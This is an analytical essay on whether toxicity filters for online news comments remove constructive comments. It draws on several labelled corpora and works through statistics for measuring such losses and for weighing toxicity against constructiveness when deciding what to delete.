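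That later paper also reprints the table of toxicity levels. Kolhatkar and colleagues then removed duplicates, which left 1,043 comments in the released corpus, but the printed percentages are still based on the original 1,121. The released file includes both labels for every comment, so readers can calculate the figures for the final corpus.

C3 is more than ten times larger. Crowd workers judged 6,516 of its 12,000 comments constructive and 5,484 not. Kolhatkar and colleagues correlated the workers' combined constructiveness scores with toxicity scores from Perspective. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 or 1 means a perfect one, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation was −0.02. Two measures based on rank order were 0.04 (Spearman) and −0.04 (Kendall). Those two normally have the same sign, so one may be a misprint, but both are so close to zero that it hardly matters. Squaring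 the Pearson correlation shows that the toxicity score accounts for 0.04% of the variation in constructiveness.

### What a near-zero correlation means for a filter

If constructiveness were unrelated to the toxicity score at every level of the score, a filter would remove constructive comments in proportion to their share of all comments. About 54% of the comments in C3 are constructive, so about 54% of the comments removed would be constructive too, whatever the threshold.

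A low toxicity score doesn't mean that a comment is constructive. "Another wonderful read! Thanks Maggie!" is civil but adds nothing. Kolhatkar and colleagues had considered that constructive comments might usually be non-toxic, but they got relatively poor results when they tried to predict constructiveness from a set of toxicity-related scores, including scores for insults, threats and obscenity. A site that wants to promote constructive comments therefore needs a separate model to find them, rather than an existing toxicity model.

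The conclusion about removals is shakier, because a correlation describes all comments together, whereas a filter acts only on the few with the highest scores. Here is an invented comment section:

| Toxicity score | Comments | Constructive share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7,000 | 52% |
| 0.4 | 2,800 | 58% |
| 0.9 | 200 | 25% |

The correlation between score and constructiveness is −0.005, even closer to zero than in C3. Yet a filter with a threshold of 0.8 would remove 50 constructive comments, compared with the 106 expected if score and constructiveness were independent. The 200 comments that the filter removes barely affect the correlation, because the many comments in the first two rows determine it.

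The pattern in this example is plausible. Brief praise and one-line reactions score low and aren't constructive, people who argue at length about politics get a little heated, and the comments at the top of the scale are mostly abuse. The human labels from 2017 look similar at the upper end. If only "toxic" and "very toxic" count as toxic, the correlation with constructiveness is just −0.11, yet 26% of the toxic comments are constructive, compared with 55% of the rest.

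Anyone judging a filter should therefore check what share of comments is constructive in each band of toxicity scores, especially the band above the filter's threshold. C3 has a toxicity score and a constructiveness label for every comment, so researchers can use it to calculate these shares for moderated news comments.

### A corpus in which a third of the comments are toxic

GermEval's training data has enough toxic comments for a firmer count. Morgan, Ranasinghe and Zampieri (2021), in *WLV-RIT at GermEval 2021*, entered the competition and published the number of comments with each combination of the three labels:

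| | Toxic | Not toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging and fact-claiming | 134 | 403 |
| Engaging only | 89 | 239 |
| Fact-claiming only | 160 | 406 |
| Neither | 739 | 1,074 |
| All | 1,122 | 2,122 |

Of the 3,244 comments, 223 were both toxic and engaging, whereas 299 would be expected if the two labels were independent. Similarly, 294 were both toxic and fact-claiming, compared with an expected 381. Toxic comments were clearly less likely than the rest to be useful by either standard, and in a sample this large, chance is very unlikely to explain the differences.

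| | Useful among toxic comments | Useful among other comments | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Globe and Mail, any toxicity | 49% | 55% | 0.80 |
| Globe and Mail, "toxic" or "very toxic" | 26% | 55% | 0.29 |
| GermEval, engaging | 20% | 30% | 0.57 |
| GermEval, fact-claiming | 26% | 38% | 0.58 |

The overlap is still large. A fifth of the toxic comments were engaging, and a third were engaging, fact-claiming or both. Among the engaging comments, 60% of the toxic ones made a factual claim, compared with 63% of the others. By that measure the toxic ones were about as substantial, although engaging comments made up a smaller share of toxic comments than of non-toxic ones.

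The correlation between "toxic" and "engaging" in these data is small, at −0.11, but the share of engaging comments falls from 30% among non-toxic comments to 20% among toxic ones. The correlation is the same for the stronger toxicity levels in the Globe and Mail comments.

GermEval's definitions count respect towards "engaging" and rudeness towards "toxic", which could reduce the overlap between the two labels. However, the respect condition can't be the main explanation, because the odds ratio is practically the same for fact-claiming comments, which only have to assert a fact or cite evidence and can be rude.

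Comment length may better explain why toxic comments are less often constructive. *FHAC at GermEval 2021* (Bornheim, Grieger and Bialonski, 2021) prints one comment, labelled only as toxic, that says just that a politician was unbearable with her brazen, arrogant grin. Another begins with a dig about somebody going round in circles, then explains that landlords can add a cost to the rent because supply and demand favour them. The coders labelled it engaging and fact-claiming, but not toxic. Arguments usually take more words than insults, so a corpus full of one-line insults will show a negative relationship between toxicity and constructiveness even if people who write at length are just as constructive when they are rude. The published counts don't separate short comments from long ones.

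### Two corpora without a published joint count

In *Constructive and Toxic Speech Detection for Open-domain Social Media Comments in Vietnamese*, Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen (2021) describe a corpus of 10,000 comments from the news site VnExpress, with 1,000 from each of ten sections such as business, sports and law. Each comment is labeled for both constructiveness and toxicity, though *SMTCE* did not use the toxicity labels. The researchers report that some constructive comments are toxic, and they take this as proof that toxic content can still give people useful information. They chart how many comments have each combination of labels but don't give the numbers.

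Even an exact count would tend to exaggerate how often useful comments are toxic in a way that matters to a moderator, because the toxic label includes mild comments. The annotators used four levels, from "non-toxic" to "very toxic", and Nguyen and colleagues merged the top three into a single toxic label because there were so few toxic comments. The lowest of the three, "quite toxic", includes expressions of disappointment that might upset some people in some contexts. Their example is a complaint that Vietnamese cars are too expensive and the roads too poor. Few sites would remove that comment, and a reader might well find it constructive.

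The written definition of "non-toxic" is also odd, because it describes comments with non-constructive content that only express emotion and don't make much sense. An annotator who took this literally would have no category for a civil, constructive comment. Presumably the training resolved this, since agreement between annotators (measured by Fleiss' kappa, which also corrects for chance) rose over five practice rounds from 0.30 to 0.59 for toxicity and from 0.22 to 0.59 for constructiveness.

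Dencker and colleagues have the most recent data. Of their 7,388 replies, 1,441 (19.5%) are constructive and 1,134 (15.3%) are hateful, but their paper doesn't report how many are both. If the two labels were independent, about 221 replies would be both, though the real number could be much higher or lower. The team releases the data on request, so other researchers could easily count them.

A three-sentence reply printed in the paper, without its labels, shows how the overlap could arise. The commenter is replying to someone who called themselves a slur for disabled people. The commenter defends people with a mental disability, saying they have no control over it, and then degrades the other person by calling them "simply an idiot".

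The joint count, when it appears, will measure something different from how often toxic news comments are constructive, because "constructive" here means prosocial. "Hateful" means expressing a wish to degrade, harass or intimidate people over politics or out of prejudice. Most comments that are both will be attacks on an attacker.

The sampling also affects the count. The English tweets come from 2,839 people who had taken part in a survey, so they are reasonably ordinary. The 1,000 replies from Reddit and Gab come from conversations that other researchers had found by searching for hateful keywords, and those researchers had already picked out prosocial responses to the hate. A single coder labelled the replies. They raise the constructive share of the English data, and they don't show how constructive people on Gab usually are.

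Classifier labels are a poor substitute for the missing count. Jev, the commercial model that Dencker and colleagues tested, found 88% of the constructive replies, but only about half of the replies it labeled constructive were correct, so it counted roughly 2,500 instead of 1,441. It found 67% of the hateful replies, and 56% of its hateful labels were correct. In Danish, fewer than a quarter of its constructive labels were correct. The team's own models did better, but one reached an F1 score of only 0.37 on hateful replies when it was also given the preceding comment. A joint count requires both labels to be correct, so errors like these could easily outnumber an overlap of a couple of hundred replies.

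### Insults and reasons

Political scientists and communication researchers have asked the narrower question of whether rude people back up what they say. Coe, Kenski and Rains (2014), in *Online and uncivil?*, analysed every article and comment that a local newspaper's website published over three weeks, more than 300 articles and 6,400 comments. Incivility was common, and uncivil commenters were no less likely than civil ones to support their claims with evidence.

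The same study also found that incivility varied with an article's topic and the sources it quoted, so the counts from The Globe and Mail, which are based on ten opinion pieces, might have been quite different with ten others. Frequent commenters were more civil than infrequent ones, so a filter will tend to remove a larger share of the comments from occasional visitors.

Rossini found that uncivil comments gave reasons more often than civil ones, with an odds ratio of about 1.6. A second study of Facebook and news sites in Brazil, by Rossini and Maia, suggests that disagreement may explain this, since people who disagreed with somebody were more likely both to justify their opinions and to be rude. A dissenter has to explain their view, but when nearly everybody under an article thinks the same, the others can just write "Exactly!" without giving reasons or being rude.

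On this account, the insult adds nothing to the argument, and the two occur together because they have a common cause. This supports asking people to drop the insult. It doesn't help a site that deletes toxic comments, because the site will still lose many of the explanations people gave for disagreeing.

The finding applies to incivility, not intolerance. According to Rossini, intolerant comments tended to appear in discussions, often about minorities or civil society groups, where participants already agreed. Participants in such discussions have no dissenter to persuade and little need to give reasons. A filter that removes only intolerant comments should therefore remove fewer arguments than one that removes all rude comments, though we can't tell from Rossini's data how many intolerant comments were useful in other ways.

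These results are hard to reconcile with GermEval, where toxic comments made factual claims much less often than other comments. Part of the contrast may be because giving a reason is easier than supplying a fact, and Rossini's coders accepted any attempt at a reason. That doesn't explain the result of Coe and colleagues, who looked at evidence. They compared commenters, while GermEval compares comments, and the platforms, countries and definitions of rudeness also differ. Applying one coding scheme to all three sets of comments would show which of these differences is responsible.

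### Testing the near-zero result

The claim that toxicity and constructiveness are unrelated rests mainly on the SFU corpus and C3, which both come from the comment section of The Globe and Mail. The newspaper had already moderated these comments. Kolhatkar and colleagues had little information about how, but they believe it filtered out abusive comments, probably by keyword, and removed comments that readers flagged. They advise caution because the worst comments are missing from the data.

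The remaining comments were mild. Only 7 of the 1,121 comments in the human-labelled sample were very toxic. *Predicting Different Types of Subtle Toxicity in Unhealthy Online Conversations* uses a larger sample of short comments from the same collection, in which 1,130 of 43,245 comments (2.6%) were hostile. Raters called 95% of that sample healthy. A near-zero correlation in such data mostly reflects the difference between polite and slightly irritable comments.

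Moderation can also change the share of toxic comments that are constructive, if moderators delete constructive and unconstructive ones at different rates. Suppose readers post 1,000 toxic comments, of which 300 are constructive. If moderators delete 80% of both kinds, 60 constructive comments and 140 others remain, so the constructive share is still 30%. But moderators may be more lenient towards a rude comment that makes a point. If they delete 80% of the unconstructive comments and only 40% of the constructive ones, 180 constructive comments and 140 others remain. The constructive share is then 56%, about the same as in C3 as a whole, and a researcher who saw only the remaining comments would conclude that toxicity and constructiveness were unrelated.

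Nobody knows whether this happened at The Globe and Mail. Kolhatkar and colleagues think a moderator might sometimes keep a fairly toxic comment if it adds something, and the comment on Trump and Clinton was kept. A keyword filter, however, doesn't evaluate arguments. The publisher's rejected comments would show whether this happened.

C3 has the further weakness that its toxicity figures come from a classifier. Random errors pull a correlation towards zero, according to a standard formula:

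observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that reflects real differences between comments rather than error. Even if it were as low as one third for both the Perspective scores and the constructiveness scores, the true correlation behind the observed −0.02 would be −0.06, which is still very weak. Random error alone therefore can't explain why the observed correlation isn't strong.

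Systematic errors in the toxicity scores could cancel out a real tendency for toxic comments to be less constructive. A careful comment about religion or immigration is likely to contain the group names that have led Perspective to rate non-toxic comments as toxic. Such false positives would add constructive comments to the high end of the toxicity scale.

The 2017 study avoids this problem by using human labels for toxicity. Its workers' irritation with a comment could influence their toxicity ratings, however, which can't happen with the Perspective scores used in C3. Both find almost no relationship between toxicity and constructiveness when most of the toxicity in the data is mild rudeness, so it is fairly safe to say that mildly rude news comments are about as constructive as polite ones. For stronger toxicity, C3 has no human labels and the 2017 study has only 42 comments, which suggest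 that a smaller share of such comments is constructive.

### Which results carry over to unmoderated platforms

Toxic and constructive comments probably overlap substantially in other comment sections too, including unmoderated ones, since rude people are unlikely to stop making arguments when nobody moderates them. In Canada and Germany, on a newspaper's site and on Facebook, people using quite different definitions labelled at least a fifth of the toxic comments in each corpus as useful. The studies of incivility in Brazil and at the local newspaper support the same conclusion, although they measured reasons and evidence instead of overall usefulness.

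The percentages won't hold on different kinds of platforms. The 49% from The Globe and Mail, a national newspaper, depends on an unusual setting in which more than half of all comments were constructive. Commenters were responding to opinion articles, not to other readers. A platform where most posts are jokes or greetings has fewer constructive comments, including toxic ones.

Odds ratios carry over better from one platform to another, because they don't change when one label is rarer or when moderators have removed toxic comments without regard to their content. They are also the same whether one starts from toxicity or from constructiveness. On a hypothetical platform where 20% of the non-toxic comments are constructive, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by GermEval's ratio of 0.57 gives odds of about 0.14 for toxic comments, or a constructive share of about 12%. The ratio of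 0.80 from The Globe and Mail would give 17%, and the ratio of 0.29 for its more toxic comments would give 7%.

For a platform with a lot of severe abuse, the lower end of that range is the better guess. In the human-labelled Globe and Mail sample, more toxic comments were less often constructive, except in the top category, which had only seven comments, too few to count as evidence. The abuse that moderators had already deleted would presumably continue the trend. Many of the additional comments on an unmoderated site are also likely to be intolerant and not just rude, and the link Rossini found between rudeness and giving reasons doesn't extend to intolerance.

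The range from 7% to 17% is wide, but a platform can cheaply estimate its own rate by having people label a random sample of its toxic comments for constructiveness. If about 12% of 400 sampled comments are constructive, the margin of sampling error is about three percentage points either way.

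## Computing how much constructive content a threshold removes

To measure how much constructive content a filter removes, a platform has to count the constructive comments among those removed. Knowing what share of its toxic comments are constructive isn't enough, because the filter will miss some toxic comments and remove some harmless ones.

### Why toxicity tests can't measure the loss

Two filters can have the same F1 and remove very different amounts of constructive content. Swapping the toxicity scores of two toxic comments, one with an argument in it and one without, doesn't change accuracy, precision or recall at any threshold. It also doesn't change F1, which is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), or the area under the curve, which is the chance that a toxic comment outscores a non-toxic one. All of these depend only on which scores went to toxic comments and which to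 non-toxic ones. But if the threshold lies between the two scores, the swap changes which comment the site deletes.

Accuracy is a poor measure even of how well a filter detects toxic comments. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish indicators of the "accuracy" of their automated moderation. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) built a filter from ten keywords and ran it on 1.7 million comments from Civil Comments, an archive of comments on news sites. Only 5.9% of these comments are toxic, so a filter that removed nothing would be 94.1% accurate. The keyword filter's accuracy was nearly 95%, although it found only 33% of the toxic comments and 42% of the comments it removed weren't toxic.

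Wei and colleagues recommend that platforms report precision and recall instead, and they treat each false positive as an interference with freedom of expression. This is a clear improvement, but both measures depend only on toxicity labels.

*"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) proves a related result, that a classifier can agree closely with human raters and still get a trend in toxicity wrong. In the paper's 1.25 million news comments, toxicity falls by 0.12 percentage points with each level of reply depth, according to the human labels. A classifier could agree with those labels at a kappa of 0.9 and flag the right number of comments, yet produce any estimate from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65. This is possible because an agreement score counts errors without recording which comments they affect.

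Researchers often choose a threshold by F1. *Identifying Constructive Conflict in Online Discussions through Controversial yet Toxicity Resilient Posts* (2025) tested thresholds from 0 to 1 on hand-labelled posts and chose 0.5, where F1 peaked at 0.68. This method is reasonable for classifying posts in a study but bad for deciding what to delete, because F1 treats a missed toxic comment and a deleted harmless one as equally serious and ignores whether either was constructive.

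### Two measures of loss

Two fractions describe the loss:

share of constructive comments removed = constructive comments removed ÷ all constructive comments

constructive share of removals = constructive comments removed ÷ all comments removed

Two rates describe how much constructive content a threshold removes. The first is the share of constructive comments that are deleted, which is the risk of deletion for a constructive comment on the site. The second is the share of deleted comments that are constructive, which is what a moderator would see when looking through the deleted comments.

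Both follow from five numbers. Let *c* be the fraction of all comments that are constructive, *t* the fraction of constructive comments that are toxic, and *u* the fraction of the other comments that are toxic. Let *r* be the filter's recall and *f* its false positive rate, and assume for now that both are the same for constructive comments as for others. Then:

share of constructive comments removed: *L* = *rt* + *f*(1 − *t*)

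share of other comments removed: *M* = *ru* + *f*(1 − *u*)

constructive share of removals: *cL* ÷ [*cL* + (1 − *c*)*M*]

Suppose a site has 100,000 comments, half of them constructive. Of the constructive comments, 17.89% are toxic, and of the others, 21.42% are, the rates Kolhatkar and Taboada found in their Globe and Mail sample. Suppose also that its toxicity filter has a recall of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.05.

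| | Constructive | Not constructive | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments | 50,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Toxic | 8,945 | 10,710 | 19,655 |
| Toxic and removed | 7,156 | 8,568 | 15,724 |
| Not toxic but removed | 2,053 | 1,964 | 4,017 |
| All removals | 9,209 | 10,532 | 19,741 |

A perfect toxicity filter would remove every toxic comment and nothing else. It would remove 17.9% of the constructive comments, and 45.5% of its removals would be constructive. The imperfect filter removes 18.4% of the constructive comments, and 46.6% of its removals are constructive. The results are close because the imperfect filter misses 1,789 comments that are both toxic and constructive, which nearly offsets the 2,053 non-toxic constructive comments it wrongly removes.

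Classifier errors account for about 22% of the constructive comments the threshold removes. The other 78% are toxic, so a more accurate classifier would remove them too.

Filters with the same F1 can remove very different numbers of constructive comments. The filter in this example has an F1 of 0.80. Another filter could make just as many errors of each kind but miss only toxic comments that are constructive and wrongly flag only comments that aren't. It would remove 5,014 constructive comments, or 10% of the total. If the errors were the other way around, it would remove 12,962, or 26%. Constructive comments could make up anywhere from 25% to 66% of removals.

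Real filters are unlikely to reach either extreme, but their errors won't be spread evenly. Yue and Vance found that the language model Claude Haiku flagged 12% of non-toxic comments that didn't contain "you" or a similar word, and 51% of those with four or more such words. For a single human rater, the figures were 6% and 10%. People who argue with another reader tend to write "you", so a filter with this bias could have a higher false positive rate for constructive comments than for others. A site should therefore measure *r* and *f* separately for its constructive comments.

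### Changing the base rate and the threshold

If only a tenth of the site's comments are constructive, the same filter still removes 18.4% of the constructive comments, but their share of removals drops from 46.6% to 8.9%. The share drops because the site has fewer constructive comments to remove. A moderator who looks through the deleted comments would find about one constructive comment in eleven and might underestimate how likely the filter is to remove a constructive comment.

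When fewer comments are toxic, classifier errors cause a larger share of the losses. Raters called 7.6% of the comments in Yue and Vance's data toxic, compared with 19.7% in the illustration. If both toxicity rates shrink proportionally to match the lower figure, and half of the comments are constructive, the filter removes 10.2% of the constructive comments. Classifier errors account for 46% of those losses instead of 22%, so a better classifier could prevent a larger share of them.

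Lowering the threshold removes more of everything. The recall and false positive rates in this table are invented, and the other assumptions are those of the original illustration:

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Share of constructive comments removed | Constructive share of removals | Constructive losses due to errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.005 | 7.6% | 45.8% | 5% |
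| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.015 | 12.0% | 46.0% | 10% |
| 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 18.4% | 46.6% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 29.3% | 47.7% | 42% |

Between the top and bottom rows, the share of constructive comments that are removed nearly quadruples, while the share of removed comments that are constructive barely changes. A site that tracked only the second measure wouldn't notice the increase in the first.

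The table treats all toxic comments alike, but in the Globe and Mail sample the more toxic ones were less often constructive. A perfect detector that removed comments rated "toxic" or "very toxic" and kept the mildly toxic ones would remove 1.8% of the constructive comments in the illustration, and 23% of its removals would be constructive. These figures are rough because they rest on 42 comments, but they suggest that removing only the more toxic comments could save far more constructive comments than improving the classifier. Raising the threshold on an ordinary toxicity score isn't a reliable way to do this, because the score doesn't measure severity.

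### What recent evaluations count as a loss

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on how thresholds affect ordinary content. Trained native speakers labelled 540,000 tweets, sampled to represent a full day on Twitter in September 2022. On average, 0.29% were hateful. No threshold gave both high precision and high recall in any of the eight languages. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which gave a yes-or-no answer instead of a score, found much of the hate but had very low precision.

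The scores ranked tweets well, and about half of the hateful ones were in the top 3.2%. But a platform that deleted everything in that range would remove roughly 22 tweets for every hateful one. Many of the highest-scoring tweets were offensive without attacking a protected group, and others quoted or mentioned hateful speech. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that automation without human review leaves more hate online and removes more legitimate speech.

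"Legitimate" here means "not hateful", so deleting a greeting counts as the same loss as deleting an eyewitness account, and deleting a hateful tweet that contains evidence doesn't count as a loss. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of commercial moderation services, similarly defines over-moderation as classifying non-hateful content as hateful, though it notes that such errors can prevent counterspeech.

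*Strategic Filtering for Content Moderation* (2025) uses a mathematical model to weigh reduced harm against the fraction of content that stays up. In its simple example, harm falls most when the cut-off is where posts are most concentrated, but protecting speech moves the cut-off towards the edge, where there are few posts. Unlike precision, the fraction left up counts the removal of correctly flagged posts as a loss, but it gives a joke and a policy proposal equal value. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) instead measures how removal distorts the discussion as a whole.

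None of these measures gives the share of removed posts that are constructive. To calculate that share, the evaluators would need to label a few hundred of the removed posts for what they contribute.

### Sampling comments to measure the loss

Before it deletes anything, a site can measure how much constructive content a threshold would remove by running the filter in the background and storing the scores. Raters who can't see the scores then label a sample of comments for constructiveness and toxicity. A site that already uses a filter has to keep the text of the comments it removes so that raters can label a sample of them.

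Suppose the site has 100,000 comments and the filter flags 2,000 of them. A random sample of 1,500 comments would contain about 30 flagged ones. If 12 of these are constructive, the estimated constructive share of removals is 40%, with a 95% interval from about 25% to 58%. If the site draws 300 comments from the flagged group and 120 are constructive, the estimate is still 40%, but the interval narrows to about 35% to 46%.

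These are Wilson intervals, which work better than the usual "plus or minus" formula when a sample is small or a share is close to 0 or 1. For an observed share *p* in a sample of *n*, with *z* = 1.96, the limits are:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The formula assumes that the comments are independent. If many come from the same article or the same quarrel, the true uncertainty is larger.

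To find the share of constructive comments removed, the site also needs to know how many constructive comments it keeps. Suppose that it spends its other 1,200 labels on unflagged comments and finds 600 constructive ones. It then has to weight the results, because it sampled the flagged comments much more heavily:

- Each flagged comment in the sample stands for 2,000 ÷ 300 = 6.67 comments, so the filter removes about 120 × 6.67 = 800 constructive comments.
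- Each unflagged one stands for 98,000 ÷ 1,200 = 81.67 comments, so about 600 × 81.67 = 49,000 constructive comments stay up.

The share of constructive comments removed is 800 ÷ 49,800, or 1.6%, with an interval of about 1.4% to 1.8%. Without the weights, the answer would be 120 ÷ 720, or 17%, about ten times too high.

Pinterest has used this kind of sampling daily for over a year to estimate how often people see content that breaks its rules (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*). Posts with higher risk scores or more views are more likely to be selected, and Pinterest divides each selected post's contribution to the estimate by its chance of selection. An inaccurate risk score widens the interval but doesn't bias the estimate.

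Uneven weights make site-wide figures somewhat less precise. Dobi and colleagues measure this loss with the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. In the example above it is about 1,250, so the 1,500 labels give site-wide figures about as precise as 1,250 labels from a simple random sample would.

It also helps to divide the flagged comments into bands by score and sample from each. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) points out that a comment just above the threshold may be less likely to deserve its label than one scoring almost 1. With results for each band, the site can calculate the loss at other thresholds without collecting new labels. Wei and colleagues found that dividing comments by score, and using a small pilot sample to decide how many to draw from each band, could halve the labelling needed to estimate how many toxic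 comments a filter had missed.

If a language model supplies the constructiveness labels, its errors will distort rare shares more than common ones. Dobi and colleagues give a standard correction:

true share = (measured share − *e*) ÷ (*s* − *e*)

Here, *s* is the fraction of constructive comments that the model labels constructive, and *e* is the fraction of other comments that it wrongly labels constructive. With *s* = 0.9 and *e* = 0.1, a true constructive share of 46.6% appears as 47.3%, but a true share of 8.9% appears as 17.1%, nearly double. People have to label some of the same removals to estimate *s* and *e*.

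### A decision rule with two scores

A loss measurement doesn't tell a site whether the loss is worth accepting. For that, the site needs to compare the harm of leaving a comment up with the value of what it would remove. Suppose that leaving up a toxic comment does harm *H*, and that removing a constructive one loses value *V*, measured in the same units. If a comment has probability *p* of being toxic and probability *q* of being constructive, the site should remove it when

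*p* × *H* > *q* × *V*

or, writing *w* for *V* ÷ *H*, when *p* > *wq*. The rule doesn't assume that toxicity and constructiveness are independent, because expected harms and values can be compared even when the two properties are related.

A single toxicity threshold can implement this rule only if comments with the same toxicity score are about equally likely to be constructive. For instance, if *q* were always 0.5 and *w* were 1.6, a threshold of 0.8 would give the correct decision for every comment. In practice, a bare insult and an angry argument can both get a high toxicity score, even though the argument is more likely to be constructive.

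Two Globe and Mail comments from earlier, the one on Trump and Clinton and "Another load of tosh from a GTA Liberal," are good test cases. Suppose that both have a 0.87 probability of being toxic, that the first has a 0.7 probability of being constructive and the second 0.05, and that the site sets *w* at 1.5.

| | Expected harm of leaving it up (*p*) | Expected value lost by removing it (*wq*) | Decision |
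|---|---|---|---|
| Trump and Clinton | 0.87 | 1.05 | Keep |
| "Another load of tosh" | 0.87 | 0.075 | Remove |

A toxicity threshold has to keep both comments or remove both. The decision on the first comment depends heavily on *w*, which is how bad the site considers losing a constructive comment relative to leaving a toxic one visible. If the site considered them equally bad (*w* = 1), it would remove both comments. It would keep the first only if *w* were at least about 1.24.

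The rule uses probabilities, but raw classifier scores often aren't probabilities, so the site can use the labelled sample to correct them. If raters judge only 60% of comments scoring around 0.87 to be toxic, the site should use 0.6 for *p*, and the Trump and Clinton comment then stays up even when *w* is 1. The harm *H* should also vary between comments. A credible threat does far more harm than the word "buffoon", so a site can set *H* high enough for threats that they are removed whatever argument they contain.

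Using a second score to protect constructive comments can also leave more toxic comments up. In the first illustration, suppose the site exempts any flagged comment that a second classifier labels constructive, and that this classifier recognises 90% of constructive comments and wrongly exempts 10% of the others. The share of constructive comments removed falls from 18.4% to 1.8%, and the constructive share of removals falls from 46.6% to 8.9%. But the site also keeps about 7,300 toxic comments that it would have removed, which lowers the share of toxic comments removed from 80% to 43%. The exemption keeps about 8,290 constructive comments that would have been removed, so it is worthwhile if *w* is above roughly 0.88.

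The second score has to come from a separate model. When Kolhatkar and colleagues tested models on C3, BERT, a language model trained on the comments' text, reached an F1 of 0.93, compared with 0.67 for a model that used only toxicity-related scores. A model that used only four simple measures of length also reached 0.93, which is a problem because anyone could keep an insult from being removed by making it longer. A convolutional neural network, which relies less on length, reached 0.92. C3 contains few very toxic comments, however, so a site should test any such model on its own flagged comments before relying on it.

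How the second score defines constructiveness matters just as much. Jigsaw's experimental constructiveness classifier is meant to identify specific or well-reasoned points made "without disrespect or provocation", according to Saltz, Jalan and Acosta (2024) in *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity*. That definition suits their goal of moving good comments to the top of a page. It would defeat the purpose of a second score, because a rude comment with a strong argument should score low and lose the protection the score is meant to give.

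### Who sets the weights

No dataset contains *w*, because it depends on how much a site's editors care about keeping arguments compared with sparing people insults. Editors who pick a toxicity threshold have already made that choice, perhaps without noticing. Suppose they delete comments with at least a 0.8 probability of being toxic, and 45% of the comments right at the threshold are constructive. If harm and value balance at the threshold, then *w* is 0.8 ÷ 0.45, so the editors are treating a lost constructive comment as about 1.8 times as bad as a visible toxic one. Once they know this number, they can debate whether it is right.

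Wei and colleagues call the threshold an implicit but intentional choice by the platform, and argue that publishing precision and recall would expose its effects. They see the choice as balancing freedom of expression against protection from discrimination, while also considering the platform's freedom to run its business. *Governing Online Speech* (Douek, 2021) describes a similar shift across content moderation, from treating each post as a right that overrides other interests to an approach based on proportionality and probability. On this view, some wrong decisions are unavoidable, and rule-makers have to choose which kind to risk.

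Under Meta's *Our approach to newsworthy content*, human reviewers already weigh the public interest in a post against the risk of harm, and can leave it up even if it may break the rules. Meta introduced this newsworthiness allowance in October 2016, after criticism for removing the "Napalm Girl" photograph from the Vietnam War. Meta rarely uses the allowance, so it doesn't help with thousands of ordinary comments that are both rude and useful.

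The people who choose the weights usually don't bear the harm. A commercial site may care most about advertisers, an editor about the quality of the argument, and a frequent target of abuse about being able to read the page. Hartmann and colleagues argue that affected communities should help define toxicity through an open process that records their disagreements instead of averaging them. The same approach would work for *w*. A site could ask each group to judge pairs of real comments, calculate the range of weights their answers imply, and apply the rule at both ends of that range to find the comments whose outcome depends on the choice of weights.

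## Finding useful comments that are mistaken for toxic ones

In the earlier illustrations, classifier errors caused between 5% and 46% of the losses of constructive comments. To prevent these losses, a site first has to find the errors, and its overall false positive rate does little to help. Suppose that 2% of a site's harmless comments quote or describe abuse to challenge or report it, and that the filter flags 20% of those but only 1% of the rest. The overall false positive rate would be only 1.4%, which hides the much higher rate for comments that challenge or report abuse.

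Real errors do cluster like this. *Lost in Moderation* audited five commercial services in 2024, using collections of text that people had already labelled as hateful or not. Two of the researchers then read 928 false positives and sorted them by kind. The table gives the main kinds as a percentage of each service's errors:

| Kind of text | Amazon | OpenAI | Google | Microsoft | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
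| Neutral sentence that names a group | 20% | 15% | 18% | 27% | 6% |
| Descriptive statement | 16% | 12% | 35% | 9% | 16% |
| Contains a slur | 16% | 13% | 5% | 16% | 23% |
| Counterspeech | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% | 9% |
| Dialect | 7% | 7% | 1% | 6% | 5% |
| Reclaimed word | 6% | 10% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Profanity | 2% | 3% | 4% | 3% | 6% |
| Hateful after all | 3% | 10% | 3% | 2% | 13% |

These figures are shares of errors, not error rates. Counterspeech makes up only 9% of Perspective's errors, but because counterspeech is uncommon, a service can flag a large fraction of it and still show a small share. The last row covers texts where the reviewers agreed with the service rather than the original label.

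### Neutral statements about groups

A classifier can learn to treat a group's name as a sign of toxicity, as with the sentence "I am a gay man". Training on HateXplain, one of the datasets in the audit, would make this more likely, because 85% of its sentences containing neutral terms for marginalised groups were labelled hateful.

Researchers have known for years that toxicity classifiers mistake useful comments for toxic ones. Dixon and colleagues published a set of template sentences for measuring this problem in 2018. In 2021, Röttger and colleagues released HateCheck, which has separate tests for known sources of error such as counterspeech, negation and reclaimed slurs. Perspective did better on HateCheck than the research models of the time, but still had trouble with all three.

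*Lost in Moderation* checked whether commercial services had since fixed the problem. The researchers replaced the name of a marginalised group with that of a dominant one and left the rest of the sentence unchanged. Using 34 pairs of terms, they made 25,738 sentence pairs from Dixon's templates and 9,190 from HateXplain. Any difference in score within a pair must come from the swapped word. Comparing false positive rates between groups can't isolate the word's effect, because the sentences about one group may be harder to judge or have worse labels.

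Terms for LGBTQIA+ people raised the score in every service and in both sets of sentences. The word "gay" raised it especially sharply, by an average of 0.24. On a site that removes comments scoring above 0.8, that increase would push a harmless comment from 0.6 to 0.84 and get it removed. Terms for Latinx people mostly lowered the score slightly, so the bias doesn't affect every minority. OpenAI's service showed the least bias overall.

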